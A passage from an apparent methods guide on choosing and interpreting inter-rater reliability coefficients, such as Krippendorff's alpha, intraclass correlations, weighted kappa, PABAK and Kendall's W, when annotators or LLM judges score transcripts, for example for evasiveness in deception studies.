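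We calculate Dₒ by multiplying each cell of the table by its distance, adding up the results and dividing by n, the number of scores. With the ordinal distance, this gives 4 × 12.25 / 10 = 4.90. We calculate Dₑ the same way, but replace each cell with the product of its row and column totals and divide by n(n − 1) instead of n. This gives 2 × (12 × 12.25 + 9 × 49 + 12 × 12.25) / 90 = 16.33.

| Distance | Dₒ | Dₑ | Alpha |
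|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Ordinal | 4.90 | 16.33 | 0.70 |
| Interval | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.70 |

Nominal alpha is lower because it weights a disagreement between 1 and 2 as heavily as one between 1 and 3, so it doesn't reflect that the annotators stayed within a point of each other. Ordinal and interval alpha are equal here only because 1s and 3s are equally common, which makes the ordinal distance from 1 to 2 the same as the distance from 2 to 3.

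The choice of distance can also change alpha substantially in real data. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) describes five observers who read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated the challenger's prospects on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 with the ordinal distance and 0.48 with the nominal distance, because most disagreements were only one rank apart.

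With the ordinal distance, the spacing between scores depends on how often annotators use each one. In another of Krippendorff's examples, the scores 1 to 5 occur 9, 13, 10, 5 and 3 times, and the squared distance is 121 between 1 and 2 but only 16 between 4 and 5. If most transcripts in a deception study get a 1 or a 2 for evasiveness, disagreements between those two scores will weigh heavily in ordinal alpha, and the same pair of scores may count differently in the next batch. The interval distance doesn't have this problem, and it is at least as defensible for a ten-point scale whose steps annotators treat as roughly even. Researchers should choose the distance before they see the results.

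### Missing ratings

In large studies, an annotator rarely scores every transcript. The two-way intraclass formulas in the previous section require a complete table, but alpha can be calculated with at least two scores per transcript. If a transcript has m scores, each ordered pair of them enters the coincidence table with a weight of 1/(m − 1), so the transcript adds m to the table's total. A transcript with a single score is excluded because it has no pairs.

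Krippendorff illustrates this with an example of four observers and twelve units, in which seven of the 48 values are missing. One unit has only one value, which leaves 40 usable values. Alpha is 0.74 with the nominal distance, 0.82 with the ordinal and 0.85 with the interval.

Hayes and Krippendorff recommend alpha as a standard measure largely because it works for any number of observers, with or without missing data, and on nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. This makes it convenient for transcript studies, but when annotators don't all rate every transcript, alpha doesn't show whether low ratings come from lenient annotators or from transcripts with milder signs of deception. Ordinal mixed models can estimate the two effects separately if the annotators' assignments overlap enough.

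### Annotator offsets

Hayes and Krippendorff argue that a measure of reliability should treat observers as interchangeable. Alpha doesn't change if two annotators swap their scores for one transcript. Alpha therefore doesn't show whether disagreement comes from one annotator who scores two points too high on every transcript or from a group of annotators who disagree haphazardly by similar amounts.

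When alpha uses the interval distance and no scores are missing, it equals 1 minus the within-transcript mean square divided by the variance of all the scores. For the six transcripts from Shrout and Fleiss, this is 1 − 6.26/7.35, or about 0.15. That is close to the ICC(1,1) of 0.17, which also ignores who gave which score. Subtracting each annotator's mean from their scores raises interval alpha to 0.73. Most of the disagreement therefore came from some annotators scoring consistently higher than others, which readers cannot tell from the original alpha alone.

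Ordinal alpha uses only the order of the scores, but offsets still reduce it because it ranks all the annotators' scores in a single pool, rather than ranking each annotator's scores separately. For the same six transcripts, it is even lower, at 0.11. If one annotator scores three transcripts 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 4, 5 and 6, they put the transcripts in the same order, but ordinal alpha is −0.29.

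Hayes and Krippendorff say that ordinal alpha for two observers is identical to Spearman's rank correlation when there are no tied ranks. Apart from a small-sample correction, this is true if each annotator ranks the transcripts, because both then use the numbers 1 to n once each. It isn't true of scores from annotators who use different parts of the scale. You therefore can't tell from a low alpha whether the annotators' rankings are sound.

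Krippendorff's alpha also describes the reliability of single ratings. Hayes and Krippendorff require a measure that doesn't depend on the number of observers, so adding annotators will not systematically raise alpha, even though it makes the panel's mean rating more reliable. For the mean, they consider Cronbach's alpha appropriate, though they object that it doesn't measure agreement. Cronbach's alpha equals ICC(3,k) when the table of ratings is complete. For the Shrout and Fleiss ratings, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.15 and Cronbach's is 0.91, so readers can learn little from a paper that reports "alpha" without specifying which one.

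### Weighted kappa, AC2 and rank correlations

Quadratic weighted kappa adapts Cohen's kappa to ordered scores by weighting each disagreement by the squared difference between the two scores, as interval alpha does. The two coefficients differ in how they calculate the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha draws random pairs from the pool of all scores, but kappa pairs a random score from one annotator with a random score from the other, which preserves each annotator's own distribution of scores.

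For the five transcripts above, the choice hardly matters, since weighted kappa is 0.69 and interval alpha is 0.70. It matters more for the two annotators who scored three transcripts 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 respectively, where weighted kappa is 0.13 and alpha is −0.29. Hayes and Krippendorff object to Cohen's kappa because its baseline is calculated from each annotator's own scoring habits, so systematic disagreement can inflate the result even though it is evidence of unreliability. The objection is sound if the aim is scores that other annotators could reproduce. Weighted kappa makes more sense for comparing two particular annotators, such as a trainee and an experienced colleague.

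The coefficients will probably differ little on most data. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) compared seven coefficients on simulated and real ratings. Quadratic weighted kappa usually led to the same conclusion about reliability as ICC(3,1), Pearson's correlation and two rank correlations. Quadratic kappa, Pearson's correlation and the ICC had similar values when the raters had similar means and variances. Researchers should therefore check the annotators' means and variances before choosing a coefficient. If these are similar, the choice is mostly a matter of convention, but if the means differ as much as in the Shrout and Fleiss table, the choice determines the result.

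Gwet's AC1 and its extension to ordered scales, AC2, correct for chance differently. Gwet assumes that annotators guess on only some items, and estimates how many from how evenly the scores spread over the scale. When nearly all the scores are the same, the estimated guessing is close to zero, so the coefficients stay close to the raw agreement. Gwet designed them this way because kappa can be very low in that situation.

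AC2 also depends on the length of the scale. Suppose one annotator scores three transcripts 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 4, 5 and 6. With quadratic weights, AC2 is −0.54 if the form offered six points and 0.58 if it offered ten, while alpha is −0.29 on either form. AC2 therefore breaks one of Hayes and Krippendorff's rules for a good measure, that scale points nobody used shouldn't affect the result. The dependence is still partly reasonable, because a gap of three points is a smaller part of a longer scale.

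Unlike these coefficients, Kendall's W measures agreement on order alone. It ranks each annotator's scores separately, adds up the ranks each transcript received, and compares the variation in these sums with the maximum possible. W is 1 if all annotators rank the transcripts identically. For the Shrout and Fleiss ratings, W is 0.89 after correcting for ties, while alpha is 0.15.

Low values of W can be misleading, however, because W can't be negative and four annotators who ranked transcripts at random would have an average W of 0.25. W is easier to interpret when converted to the average rank correlation between pairs of annotators, which is about 0.85 for these ratings. W also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The annotator from the first section who used only scores from 4 to 7 would have a perfect W with a colleague who used the whole scale, although the consistency coefficient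 for those two was 0.60.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Do offsets lower it? | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | Match between single scores from interchangeable annotators | Yes | Any number, with gaps |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Match between the scores of two particular annotators | Yes, usually less than alpha | Two, or an average over pairs |
| Gwet's AC2 | Match between single scores, assuming little guessing when one score dominates | Yes | Any number, with gaps |
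| Spearman's or Kendall's rank correlation | Match between two annotators' orderings | No | Two |
| Kendall's W | Match between several annotators' orderings | No | Any number, without gaps |

### Rare features

Some features that matter in deception research are rare. A model might flatly deny having done something in three transcripts out of three hundred. Two annotators looking for such denials will agree on nearly every transcript, but kappa and alpha can be very low.

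Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, provide a good example. They wanted to know which rhetorical strategies a language model used when it argued against conspiracy theories. GPT-4o coded the model's sentences, and the researchers checked 300 of them against the majority vote of nine to eleven people. For the strategy of using stories, metaphors or examples, GPT-4o agreed with the human majority on 98% of the sentences, but kappa was only 0.24. This comparison is between a model and a human majority, but the arithmetic is the same for two human annotators. In numbers of sentences, the results were:

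| | Human majority: present | Human majority: absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: present | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o: absent | 2 | 293 |

GPT-4o found the strategy in five sentences and the human majority found it in three. Two coders who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree on 97.4% of the sentences, almost always because both said "absent". Kappa is the actual agreement beyond chance (0.6 percentage points) divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance (2.6 points), which gives 0.24. Nominal alpha is also 0.24.

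Such a kappa also can't support strong conclusions, because a different human judgment on one sentence would change it substantially. If the human majority had accepted two of GPT-4o's five sentences instead of one, kappa would have been 0.44. If it had accepted none, kappa would have been about −0.01.

One response is to use a coefficient that depends less on prevalence (how common the feature is). For yes-or-no codes, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes chance agreement at one half, so it equals twice the observed agreement minus one. In the example, PABAK is 0.96 and Gwet's AC1 is 0.98, with chance agreement for AC1 estimated at 2.6% rather than 97.4%.

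In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting PABAK alongside kappa. They compared how a researcher and an LLM judge (a language model given the same task) coded 19 conversation transcripts. For both validation (praising the user's insight) and sycophancy, the two coders disagreed on one transcript, so agreement was 94.7% and PABAK was 0.895. But kappa was 0.64 for sycophancy and exactly 0 for validation. The kappas differed only because both coders judged one transcript free of sycophancy, whereas the judge found validation in all 19. Both coders found a third technique in every transcript, so kappa was undefined despite perfect agreement. Frantzi and colleagues reasonably conclude that kappa was uninformative in such cases because the codes hardly varied, and that it wasn't evidence of inconsistent coding.

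PABAK contains no information beyond the percentage of agreement. For two categories, it equals an older coefficient, S, which Hayes and Krippendorff reject because rarely used categories inflate it. A coder who marked all 300 conspiracy sentences "absent" without reading them would agree with the human majority on 99%. That coder would score higher than GPT-4o on raw agreement, PABAK and AC1, but would have a kappa of 0 and find none of the three sentences that contained the strategy.

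For deception research, the second argument is stronger, because the rare cases are usually the reason for the study. A high PABAK shows that the annotators seldom contradict each other across the whole set, which may be enough for estimating that a feature is rare, but it can't show that they recognise the feature when it occurs. Agreement on the positive cases complements kappa better. For the stories and metaphors, it is 2 × 1 / (5 + 3) = 0.25. Costello and colleagues report this measure under its machine-learning name, F1. Researchers should also print the four counts so that readers can see how few cases the figure depends on. A single shared positive gives any formula little information, so the remedy is to have annotators rate more transcripts that are likely to contain the feature.

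Skewed ratings can also lower alpha on an ordinal scale. If nearly every transcript scores 1 for evasiveness, random pairs of scores will nearly always match, so the expected disagreement is small and a few one-point differences can bring alpha close to zero.

### Several coefficients for the same ratings

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, computed both alpha and intraclass correlations for a set of seven-point ratings. Three psychology students rated 300 questionnaire items (statements such as "I feel intense pain") on six properties, after practising on 20 others. They rated short statements rather than transcripts, but the design is otherwise close to that of a transcript study. The results for three of the properties were:

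| Property | ICC(3,1) | ICC(3,3) | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| How pleasant the content is | 0.758 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Beliefs and judgments about the world | 0.809 | 0.927 | 0.481 |
| Dependence on specifically human circumstances | 0.158 | 0.361 | 0.098 |

The three annotators' mean scores for pleasantness were almost identical (3.75, 3.75 and 3.76), and alpha was close to the consistency of a single annotator.

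All three coefficients are low for dependence on human circumstances. One annotator's mean score was about a point higher than the others', but ICC(3,1), which disregards such offsets, is still only 0.158. The annotators therefore also disagreed about which items depended more on human life. Averaging their ratings raises the figure only to 0.361, and by the Spearman–Brown formula, it would take sixteen annotators to reach 0.75. Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that agreement this low limits the usefulness of the rating in their analysis.

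The ratings of beliefs and judgments are more puzzling, because their ICC(3,1) is the highest of the six properties but their alpha is below 0.5. The cause is probably how the annotators used the bottom of the scale. One gave the lowest score to 63% of the items, another to 23% and the third to 10%. When so many scores are 1s, the ordinal distance between a 1 and its neighbours becomes large, so alpha treats a 1 against a 2 as a serious disagreement. The intraclass correlation treats it as a one-point difference on a seven-point scale. Interval alpha, which the paper doesn't report, would help to test this explanation. Differences between the annotators' means (2.26, 3.01 and 2.75) can't explain much of the gap, because they would lower an absolute-agreement coefficient by only a few hundredths.

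Reporting the intraclass correlations alongside the alphas takes one extra column, and here it might have kept a researcher from abandoning the rating of beliefs. The alphas are still useful because a researcher without them might have missed that the annotators disagreed about what deserved a 1.

### Conventional cut-offs

Researchers often compare a coefficient with a published cut-off and call the ratings reliable if it passes. Three sets of cut-offs are common:

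| Source | Coefficient | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis | Alpha | 0.800 or above to rely on the data; 0.667 to 0.800 for tentative conclusions only |
| Landis and Koch (1977) | Kappa | Up to 0.20 slight; to 0.40 fair; to 0.60 moderate; to 0.80 substantial; above that almost perfect |
| Koo and Li (2016) | Intraclass correlation | Below 0.5 poor; to 0.75 moderate; to 0.9 good; above that excellent |

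None of these cutoffs comes from a study of how much unreliability a particular analysis can tolerate. Krippendorff's figures are a recommendation to content analysts about how cautious to be. Landis and Koch needed labels for the kappas in an example and called their divisions arbitrary. Koo and Li offer theirs as a rule of thumb.

The same value can also get different labels. Hayes and Krippendorff call the alpha of 0.76 in their newspaper example modest, but 0.76 would be substantial as a kappa on Landis and Koch's scale and good as an intraclass correlation on Koo and Li's. Changing the distance used to compute alpha can move it across a cut-off. For the five transcripts at the start of this section, the nominal alpha of 0.45 is below Krippendorff's lower cut-off and the ordinal alpha of 0.70 is above it, although both are computed from the same scores.

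How much agreement is adequate depends on how the ratings will be used. In their study of the 0.8 cut-off for computational linguistics, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) point out that content analysts in the 1970s used their data to correlate two variables, whereas computational linguists now use hand-coded data quite differently. Even for a correlation, the kind of disagreement matters as well as the amount. Random disagreement mostly weakens a correlation, but systematic disagreement can create one, for example if the harshest annotator happens to score most of the transcripts from the deceptive condition. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) proposes separate measures of the two to accompany alpha, because a single coefficient doesn't distinguish them.

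Hayes and Krippendorff suggest deciding on the lowest acceptable alpha for the research problem, then estimating the probability that the true value is below it. They estimate this by bootstrapping, recomputing alpha for 10,000 random resamples of the data. For the newspaper ratings, the 95% interval was 0.71 to 0.81. The probability that the true alpha was below 0.70 was about 1%, and below 0.80 about 95%. They dismiss the usual test of whether agreement exceeds chance as irrelevant, since ratings can easily pass it and still be far too unreliable to use.

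Their interval may be too narrow because they resample pairs of judgments. Five annotators produce ten pairs for one article, but these pairs share the same five judgments, so they contain less information than ten independent pairs would. Plisiecki and colleagues instead resample whole items and keep each item's three ratings together, which is safer for transcripts. The probability of falling short of a minimum is still only as meaningful as that minimum, which researchers have to justify by what they plan to do with the scores.

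## When can rankings be trusted although score levels cannot?

A low reliability coefficient is not enough reason to discard the scores but keep the ranking. It can have three causes, and only one of them leaves the ranking much more trustworthy than the score levels, while another does the opposite. The Shrout and Fleiss ratings seem to support keeping the ranking, since the four annotators put the six transcripts in nearly the same order even though a single annotator's score had an absolute-agreement reliability of only 0.29.

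### Three studies with the same coefficient

Suppose four annotators score every transcript for evasiveness in each of three studies. Study A has the variance components of the Shrout and Fleiss ratings. Studies B and C have invented components that give the same ICC(2,1) as Study A.

| | Study A: large offsets | Study B: large residual | Study C: similar transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript variance | 2.56 | 2.56 | 0.42 |
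| Offset variance | 5.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual variance | 1.02 | 6.26 | 1.02 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| ICC(2,4) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ICC(3,1) | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| ICC(3,4) | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Standard error of one score, in points | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

In study A, the offsets lower both absolute-agreement coefficients but leave the consistency of the panel mean at 0.91, so the panel's mean scores rank the transcripts reliably even though their levels can't be trusted.

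In study B, the annotators have no offsets, but their scores for the same transcript scatter with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Consistency differs from absolute agreement only in ignoring offsets, so here both are 0.29 for single scores, and the ranking is no more trustworthy than the score levels. Averaging four scores raises both to 0.62.

Study C has the same residual variance as study A, so its annotators are just as precise once offsets are removed. The coefficient is low because the transcripts barely differ, as could easily happen if a researcher collected one well-behaved model's replies to similar questions. A single score is accurate to about one point on a ten-point scale, which is precise enough for many purposes, but the transcripts' true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.65 points. The score levels are therefore fairly trustworthy and the ranking is weak, which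 is the opposite of the tempting inference. If the same annotators had scored transcripts as varied as those in study A, one annotator's reliability would have been 0.71.

Studies B and C share every coefficient in the table, so no intraclass correlation can distinguish them. Without offsets, the coefficient depends only on q, the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true scores. It equals 1/(1 + q²), a formula that Liljequist and colleagues use to judge how high a coefficient should be. A coefficient of 0.8 means that the error is half as large as the spread of true scores, and 0.29 means that it is about 1.6 times as large. Study B has 2.5 points of error against a spread of 1.6, and study C has 1.0 against 0.65, so the ratio is about the same in both. A researcher can tell the two cases apart only by looking at the components in points.

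### The chance of ordering two transcripts correctly

A reliability of 0.62 is easier to interpret when converted to the probability that the panel puts two randomly chosen transcripts in the order of their true scores, because most readers can't tell from the reliability alone how far to trust a ranking.

The probability depends on the correlation between the difference in the two transcripts' true scores and the difference in their panel means. The first difference has variance 2σₜ². The second has variance 2(σₜ² + σₑ²/k) because it also contains the averaged residuals. Annotators' offsets cancel if the same annotators scored both transcripts. The covariance of the two differences is 2σₜ², so their correlation is √R, where R is the consistency reliability of the panel mean, ICC(3,k).

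The panel gets the order right when the two differences have the same sign. For two normally distributed variables with mean zero and correlation ρ, the probability of this is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The chance of a correct order is therefore

P = 1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π

with the arcsine in radians. Baker (2026), in *Psychometric Tests*, derives the same formula for tests with several questions, where it gives the chance that the better of two people gets the better score. At R = 0 it gives 0.5, which is a coin toss, and at R = 1 it gives 1.

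Baker also gives an integral for a harder task, which is finding the extreme cases. It is the probability that someone whose true score is in the top 5% also has an observed score in the top 5%. Deception researchers face this task when they pick out the most evasive transcripts for closer reading. For the three studies, the two formulas give:

| Scores | Reliability | Random pair in the right order | True top 5% found in the observed top 5% |
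|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of four, study A | 0.91 | 0.90 | 75% |
| One annotator, study A | 0.71 | 0.82 | 55% |
| Panel of four, study B or C | 0.62 | 0.79 | 48% |
| One annotator, study B or C | 0.29 | 0.68 | 27% |

Even the best of these rankings contains many errors. A hundred transcripts form 4,950 pairs, and with a 0.90 probability of ordering a pair correctly, the panel would get about 480 of them wrong. Baker treats the top-5% probability like the power of a statistical test, for which 0.8 is the usual minimum, and concludes that a measure needs a reliability of at least 0.9 to be useful for identifying the top 5%. The panel in study A just meets that requirement, at 0.91, but finds only 75% of the true top 5%, which is below the 0.8 minimum. It is therefore less dependable for picking out extreme transcripts than for ordering two randomly chosen ones.

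Putting study A's ICC(2,4) of 0.62 into the formula would give 0.79 instead of 0.90, because ICC(2,4) includes offsets between annotators, which can't affect the order when the same annotators score both transcripts. If different annotators had scored the two transcripts, the offsets would no longer cancel and 0.79 would be closer to the truth.

The formula averages over all possible pairs of transcripts, so its result depends on how far apart the transcripts are. Study C's overall figure is only 0.79 because so few of its pairs are a full point apart. The median gap between two transcripts is 0.6 points in study C and 1.5 in study A. If two transcripts truly differ by one point, the panels in studies A and C would each order them correctly about 92% of the time, since their residual variance is the same, and the panel in study B about 71% of the time. A researcher with data like study C's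 can therefore still trust the order of the few pairs that are far apart.

The probabilities also assume normal distributions, which is doubtful for evasiveness scores if most transcripts get a 1 or a 2. Single annotators also usually give whole numbers, so ties are a problem. Baker gives a related formula for the chance that two sets of scores order a pair of transcripts the same way, which researchers can check against their own data. With equal reliabilities, the chance is 1/2 + arcsin(R)/π, which predicts that two single annotators in study A would agree on about 75% of pairs. In the actual Shrout and Fleiss table, annotators agree on 68 of the 75 comparisons without ties, or 91%. Six transcripts are far too few to refute the formula. However, annotators can agree on order better than the consistency coefficient suggests, because it also counts unequal gaps between scores as error.

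The estimate of R is uncertain because there are so few transcripts. The 95% interval for ICC(C,1) in study A ran from 0.34 to 0.95, which corresponds to an ordering probability between 0.81 and 0.96 for a panel of four.

### How far off the panel's level can be

The panel mean still contains the average of the four annotators' offsets, which in study A has a standard deviation of about 1.15 points. That average shifts every transcript's score by the same amount, without changing the ranking. The panel's residual error is smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points per transcript.

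Rating more transcripts doesn't reduce a shared error of this kind. Liljequist and colleagues make the general point that adding subjects cannot remove measurement bias. Adding annotators does reduce the error, but slowly. A panel would need 21 annotators to bring the standard deviation of its level down to half a point.

The estimate of 1.15 is also imprecise because it comes from only four annotators. An approximate 95% interval runs from 0.6 points to more than 4. A pilot of this size can show that offsets are large, but not precisely how large they would be in another panel.

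Panels that rank transcripts identically can still produce different figures for a statement such as "30% of transcripts were evasive", because the figure depends on the panel's overall scoring level. If a transcript counts as evasive when its panel mean is 6 or more, and panel means follow a normal distribution, a panel at the long-run average level would call 34% of study A's transcripts evasive. A panel one standard deviation higher would call 60% of the same transcripts evasive, and a panel one standard deviation lower would call 13% evasive.

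The levels in study B are unreliable for a different reason. Each panel mean is off by about 1.25 points, but the errors vary from one transcript to the next, so they don't shift the whole set up or down, and averages over many transcripts are much more accurate. The errors do spread the panel means out, which makes some transcripts look more extreme than they are. If study B had the same overall mean as study A, about 1% of its transcripts would have true scores of 9 or more, but over 3% would have panel means that high.

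Study C supports rough statements about score levels. If its mean is also 5.3, nearly all of its transcripts have true scores between 4 and 6.6, and a panel mean is typically within half a point of the true score. The researchers could safely report that the model was moderately evasive throughout and never extremely so. They still couldn't classify individual transcripts with a cut-off of 6, because so many true scores lie close to it. An offset variance of zero among four colleagues also doesn't guarantee that annotators from outside the group would use the scale the same way.

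### Claims that need levels and claims that need only order

What a researcher wants to claim therefore decides which errors matter. These claims depend on the level of the scores:

- A transcript is evasive because it scores at least 6.
- In a set of transcripts, 30% were evasive.
- One laboratory's transcripts were more evasive than those another laboratory's panel scored.
- A new model is less evasive than last year's, when different annotators scored each model.

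The comparison between laboratories is the easiest to get wrong, because both panels may have excellent internal consistency and still score at different levels. If each laboratory hires four annotators like those in study A, the difference between the two panels' levels has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the panels could differ by three points on identical transcripts just because they have different annotators.

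Other claims need only the order, provided that the same annotators scored everything under comparison:

- One transcript is more evasive than another.
- These ten transcripts are the most evasive in the set.
- Transcripts with higher evasiveness scores also tend to contain more omissions.
- Transcripts from the induced half of the study tend to score higher than the rest.

A claim about the size of a difference, such as "induced transcripts scored 1.5 points higher", requires more than correct rankings but less than correct score levels. A constant offset in an annotator's scores cancels out of the difference, but the size of the difference still depends on how widely the annotator spreads the scores. An annotator who uses only the middle of the scale will report a smaller difference than one who uses all of it.

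The wording of a decision rule can determine whether it needs reliable score levels or only reliable rankings. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* gives admission to a school's creativity programme on the basis of a score as an example of an absolute decision, which depends on score levels. That is right if the school admits everyone above a fixed score. If it admits the ten best pupils, an offset shared by all the scores makes no difference. Similarly, researchers with unreliable score levels can choose transcripts for closer reading by taking the top twenty instead of everything above 7. They then can't conclude that a set contained no evasive transcripts, because there is always a top twenty.

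Offsets can seriously distort decisions based on score levels. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models score 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores correlated about equally with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but their average levels differed by up to 219 points. With the worst-placed model, the share of false fails at a pass mark was 56%. Switching from one model version to another also made pupils' performance appear to fall by 133 points when it hadn't.

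Human annotators may be much closer in level than these model graders. On a set of English essays in the same audit, two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the score range, and the models by 15% to 33%. Training seems able to make offsets small, so annotation teams should check for offsets before assuming that they cause a low coefficient.

### Human experts and model judges in mental health

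*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published comparison of the two kinds of coefficient on language-model output. Part of it looks more like study C, although it appears to fit study A at first. The paper used 1,000 mental health conversations with replies from nine language models and a human. Three experts with psychiatric training rated each reply from 1 to 5 on seven attributes without knowing who wrote it. Four language models rated the same replies as judges. For each judge and attribute, Badawi and colleagues computed ICC(C,1) for consistency with the experts and ICC(A,1) for absolute agreement.

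Each coefficient compares a judge's mean scores for nine models, averaged over conversations, with the experts' mean scores. It measures whether the judge and the experts agree on which models give better replies on average. It is only weak evidence of agreement on single replies, which is probably lower. The table gives the range of coefficients across the four judges and the range of the experts' mean scores across the nine models.

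| Attribute | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Experts' means for the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85–0.95 | 0.48–0.84 | 3.07–4.51 |
| Informativeness | 0.86–0.92 | 0.68–0.92 | 3.32–4.76 |
| Empathy | 0.84–0.91 | 0.29–0.50 | 3.62–4.60 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73–0.90 | 0.39–0.74 | 3.20–4.72 |
| Understanding | 0.36–0.87 | 0.18–0.81 | 4.07–4.89 |
| Relevance | 0.31–0.73 | 0.14–0.74 | 4.08–4.89 |
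| Safety | 0.26–0.69 | 0.12–0.60 | 4.46–4.96 |

Guidance is the clearest case in which rankings can be trusted although score levels cannot. GPT-4o's consistency with the experts was 0.85, but its absolute agreement was 0.48, largely because it scored replies 0.77 points higher on average. For informativeness, most of the judges' score levels were sound too. Three of the four judges had almost the same value for both coefficients, and only GPT-4o scored clearly too high.

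The gap is widest for empathy, where every judge scored at least 0.58 points above the experts. Correcting the judges' levels may not be enough, because their rankings are also uncertain. Badawi and colleagues are right to treat these rankings as unproven, since nine models are a small sample and the intervals are wide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's consistency on empathy is 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96. For helpfulness, Gemini 2.5 Flash's value is 0.73, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.83.

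For safety and relevance, both coefficients are poor for most judges. Badawi and colleagues give the range of absolute agreement for these two attributes as 0.12 to 0.28, which leaves out Claude's much higher values of 0.60 and 0.74. The judges may lack the necessary expertise, as they suggest, but the narrow ranges in the last column of the table are another possible explanation. The experts gave all nine models nearly the same score for safety, so there was little difference for a judge to reproduce, and the three attributes with the narrowest ranges also have the lowest consistency.

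The mean squared difference between judges' and experts' scores was smallest for safety, at about 0.5, even though safety was the attribute on which judges were worst at reproducing the experts' ranking. For guidance, the difference was between 0.9 and 1.5. Badawi and colleagues consider squared error misleading because it makes unreliable ratings look good. This is a reasonable concern, since a judge can achieve a small error on a set of safe replies by giving nearly everything a 5, and o4-mini's average safety score was 4.97. Neither squared error nor agreement in ranking shows whether the judges would recognise an unsafe reply. Testing that would require a set with more unsafe replies.

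### Different means without a uniform offset

A large difference between annotators' means is not enough by itself to establish the pattern in study A. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models respond to misinformation, two people rated 180 short generated claims from 1 to 5 on how trustworthy each would feel to an average reader. One annotator's mean was 3.53 and the other's was 2.75. ICC(2,1) was 0.39.

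Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores constant offsets, was only 0.44. It would be much higher if a constant offset were the main cause of the disagreement. Removing the difference in means would raise the intraclass correlation to a little under 0.5, as estimated from the reported means and spread. The annotators therefore disagreed about the order of the claims as well as the level of the scores. Kanaan and colleagues also found that the disagreement was concentrated in the middle and upper part of the scale, so subtracting 0.8 from one annotator's scores would overcorrect some claims and undercorrect others. They sensibly describe the ratings of individual claims as noisy and don't argue that the ranking can still be trusted.

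In the same study, two annotators also compared 200 pairs of claims and said which claim in each pair seemed more trustworthy, with ties allowed. They gave the same answer for 174 pairs, or 87%. With a single-annotator reliability just under 0.5, Baker's formula predicts that two sets of scores would order only about two-thirds of pairs the same way. The comparison is loose because the pairs were a different sample and the formula doesn't account for ties. Still, researchers who need only a ranking may do better to ask annotators to compare items directly than to derive the ranking from scores.

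Sometimes rankings cannot be trusted either. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), language-model judges scored two question-answering systems on 13 questions. Agreement on score levels and agreement on rankings were both highest for the criterion with the most concrete definition and close to zero for the most holistic one.

### Finding the cause

The first things to check are the variance components, in points of the scale as well as percentages. A large offset component suggests a case like study A, a large residual suggests one like study B, and a small transcript component with a residual of about a point suggests one like study C. Whether a component counts as large depends on the intended claim. An offset standard deviation of half a point hardly matters for a comparison of extremes, but it could decide many cases near a cut-off.

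Comparing absolute agreement with consistency shows how much of the problem comes from offsets. Consistency measures agreement on relative position, but Liljequist and colleagues interpret it more concretely, as an estimate of the reliability the scores would have after correcting each annotator's offset. If consistency is low, correcting the offsets won't be enough.

Both steps assume that an annotator's offset is the same for every transcript. Researchers should check this by plotting each pair of annotators' scores against each other, with a diagonal line marking equal scores. A uniform offset appears as a band parallel to the diagonal. If one annotator uses less of the scale, the band is flatter or steeper. Noise produces a shapeless cloud, and a set of similar transcripts produces a small clump. In ratings like those from Kanaan and colleagues, the points would move away from the diagonal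 in only some parts of the scale.

Plots can also reveal a single score that accounts for much of the disagreement. In the Shrout and Fleiss table, annotator 4 gave transcript 2 a score of 2, although the transcript's mean and the annotator's offset predict about 4.4. That score accounts for 37% of the residual sum of squares. In a real study, someone should reread the transcript before blaming the annotators in general.

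If the offsets are roughly uniform and the claim is about order, centring is usually enough. The researcher subtracts each annotator's mean from their scores to put all the annotators on the same level. In a fully crossed design, this doesn't change the order of the panel means, but it makes the scores easier to compare. Centring matters when some ratings are missing, but it is safe only if the annotators scored the same transcripts or comparable ones. Otherwise, if one annotator got the most evasive transcripts, centring would subtract real evasiveness along with the offset.

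Centring can't establish the correct score level. It moves the four annotators in study A to their common mean, but that mean is still off by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of 1.15 points. Recomputing absolute agreement on the centred scores would raise it from 0.29 to 0.75, but only because centring removes the differences between these four annotators' average scores.

Claims about score levels require recalibrating the panel against anchors, which are transcripts that already have reference scores. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) gives the usual argument for this approach, which is that adding 0.3 corrects a grader who is always 0.3 points too low, but a grader who puts students in the wrong order can't be corrected so easily. In Sunkavalli's audit, calibration against human scores reduced the worst share of false fails from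 56% to 10% and the spurious decline of 133 points to almost nothing. Between 30 and 100 anchor essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could correct, but disagreements about particular essays remained.

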